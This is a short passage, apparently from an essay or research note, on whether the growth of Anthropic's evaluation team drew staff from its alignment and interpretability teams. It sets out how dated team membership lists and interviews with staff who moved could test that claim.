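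This evidence covers one company, and mostly 2024. Anthropic may have differed, since its evaluation team was growing while its alignment and interpretability teams remained open. Testing the claim there would require dated membership lists for all three teams over several years. If evaluation grew by ten people while the other two teams shrank by eight, and most of those eight moved to evaluation, then evaluation was probably draining staff from the other teams. If all three grew, the other two might still have grown faster without competition from evaluation. Interviews with the people who moved would be the best way to find out what they would otherwise have done.
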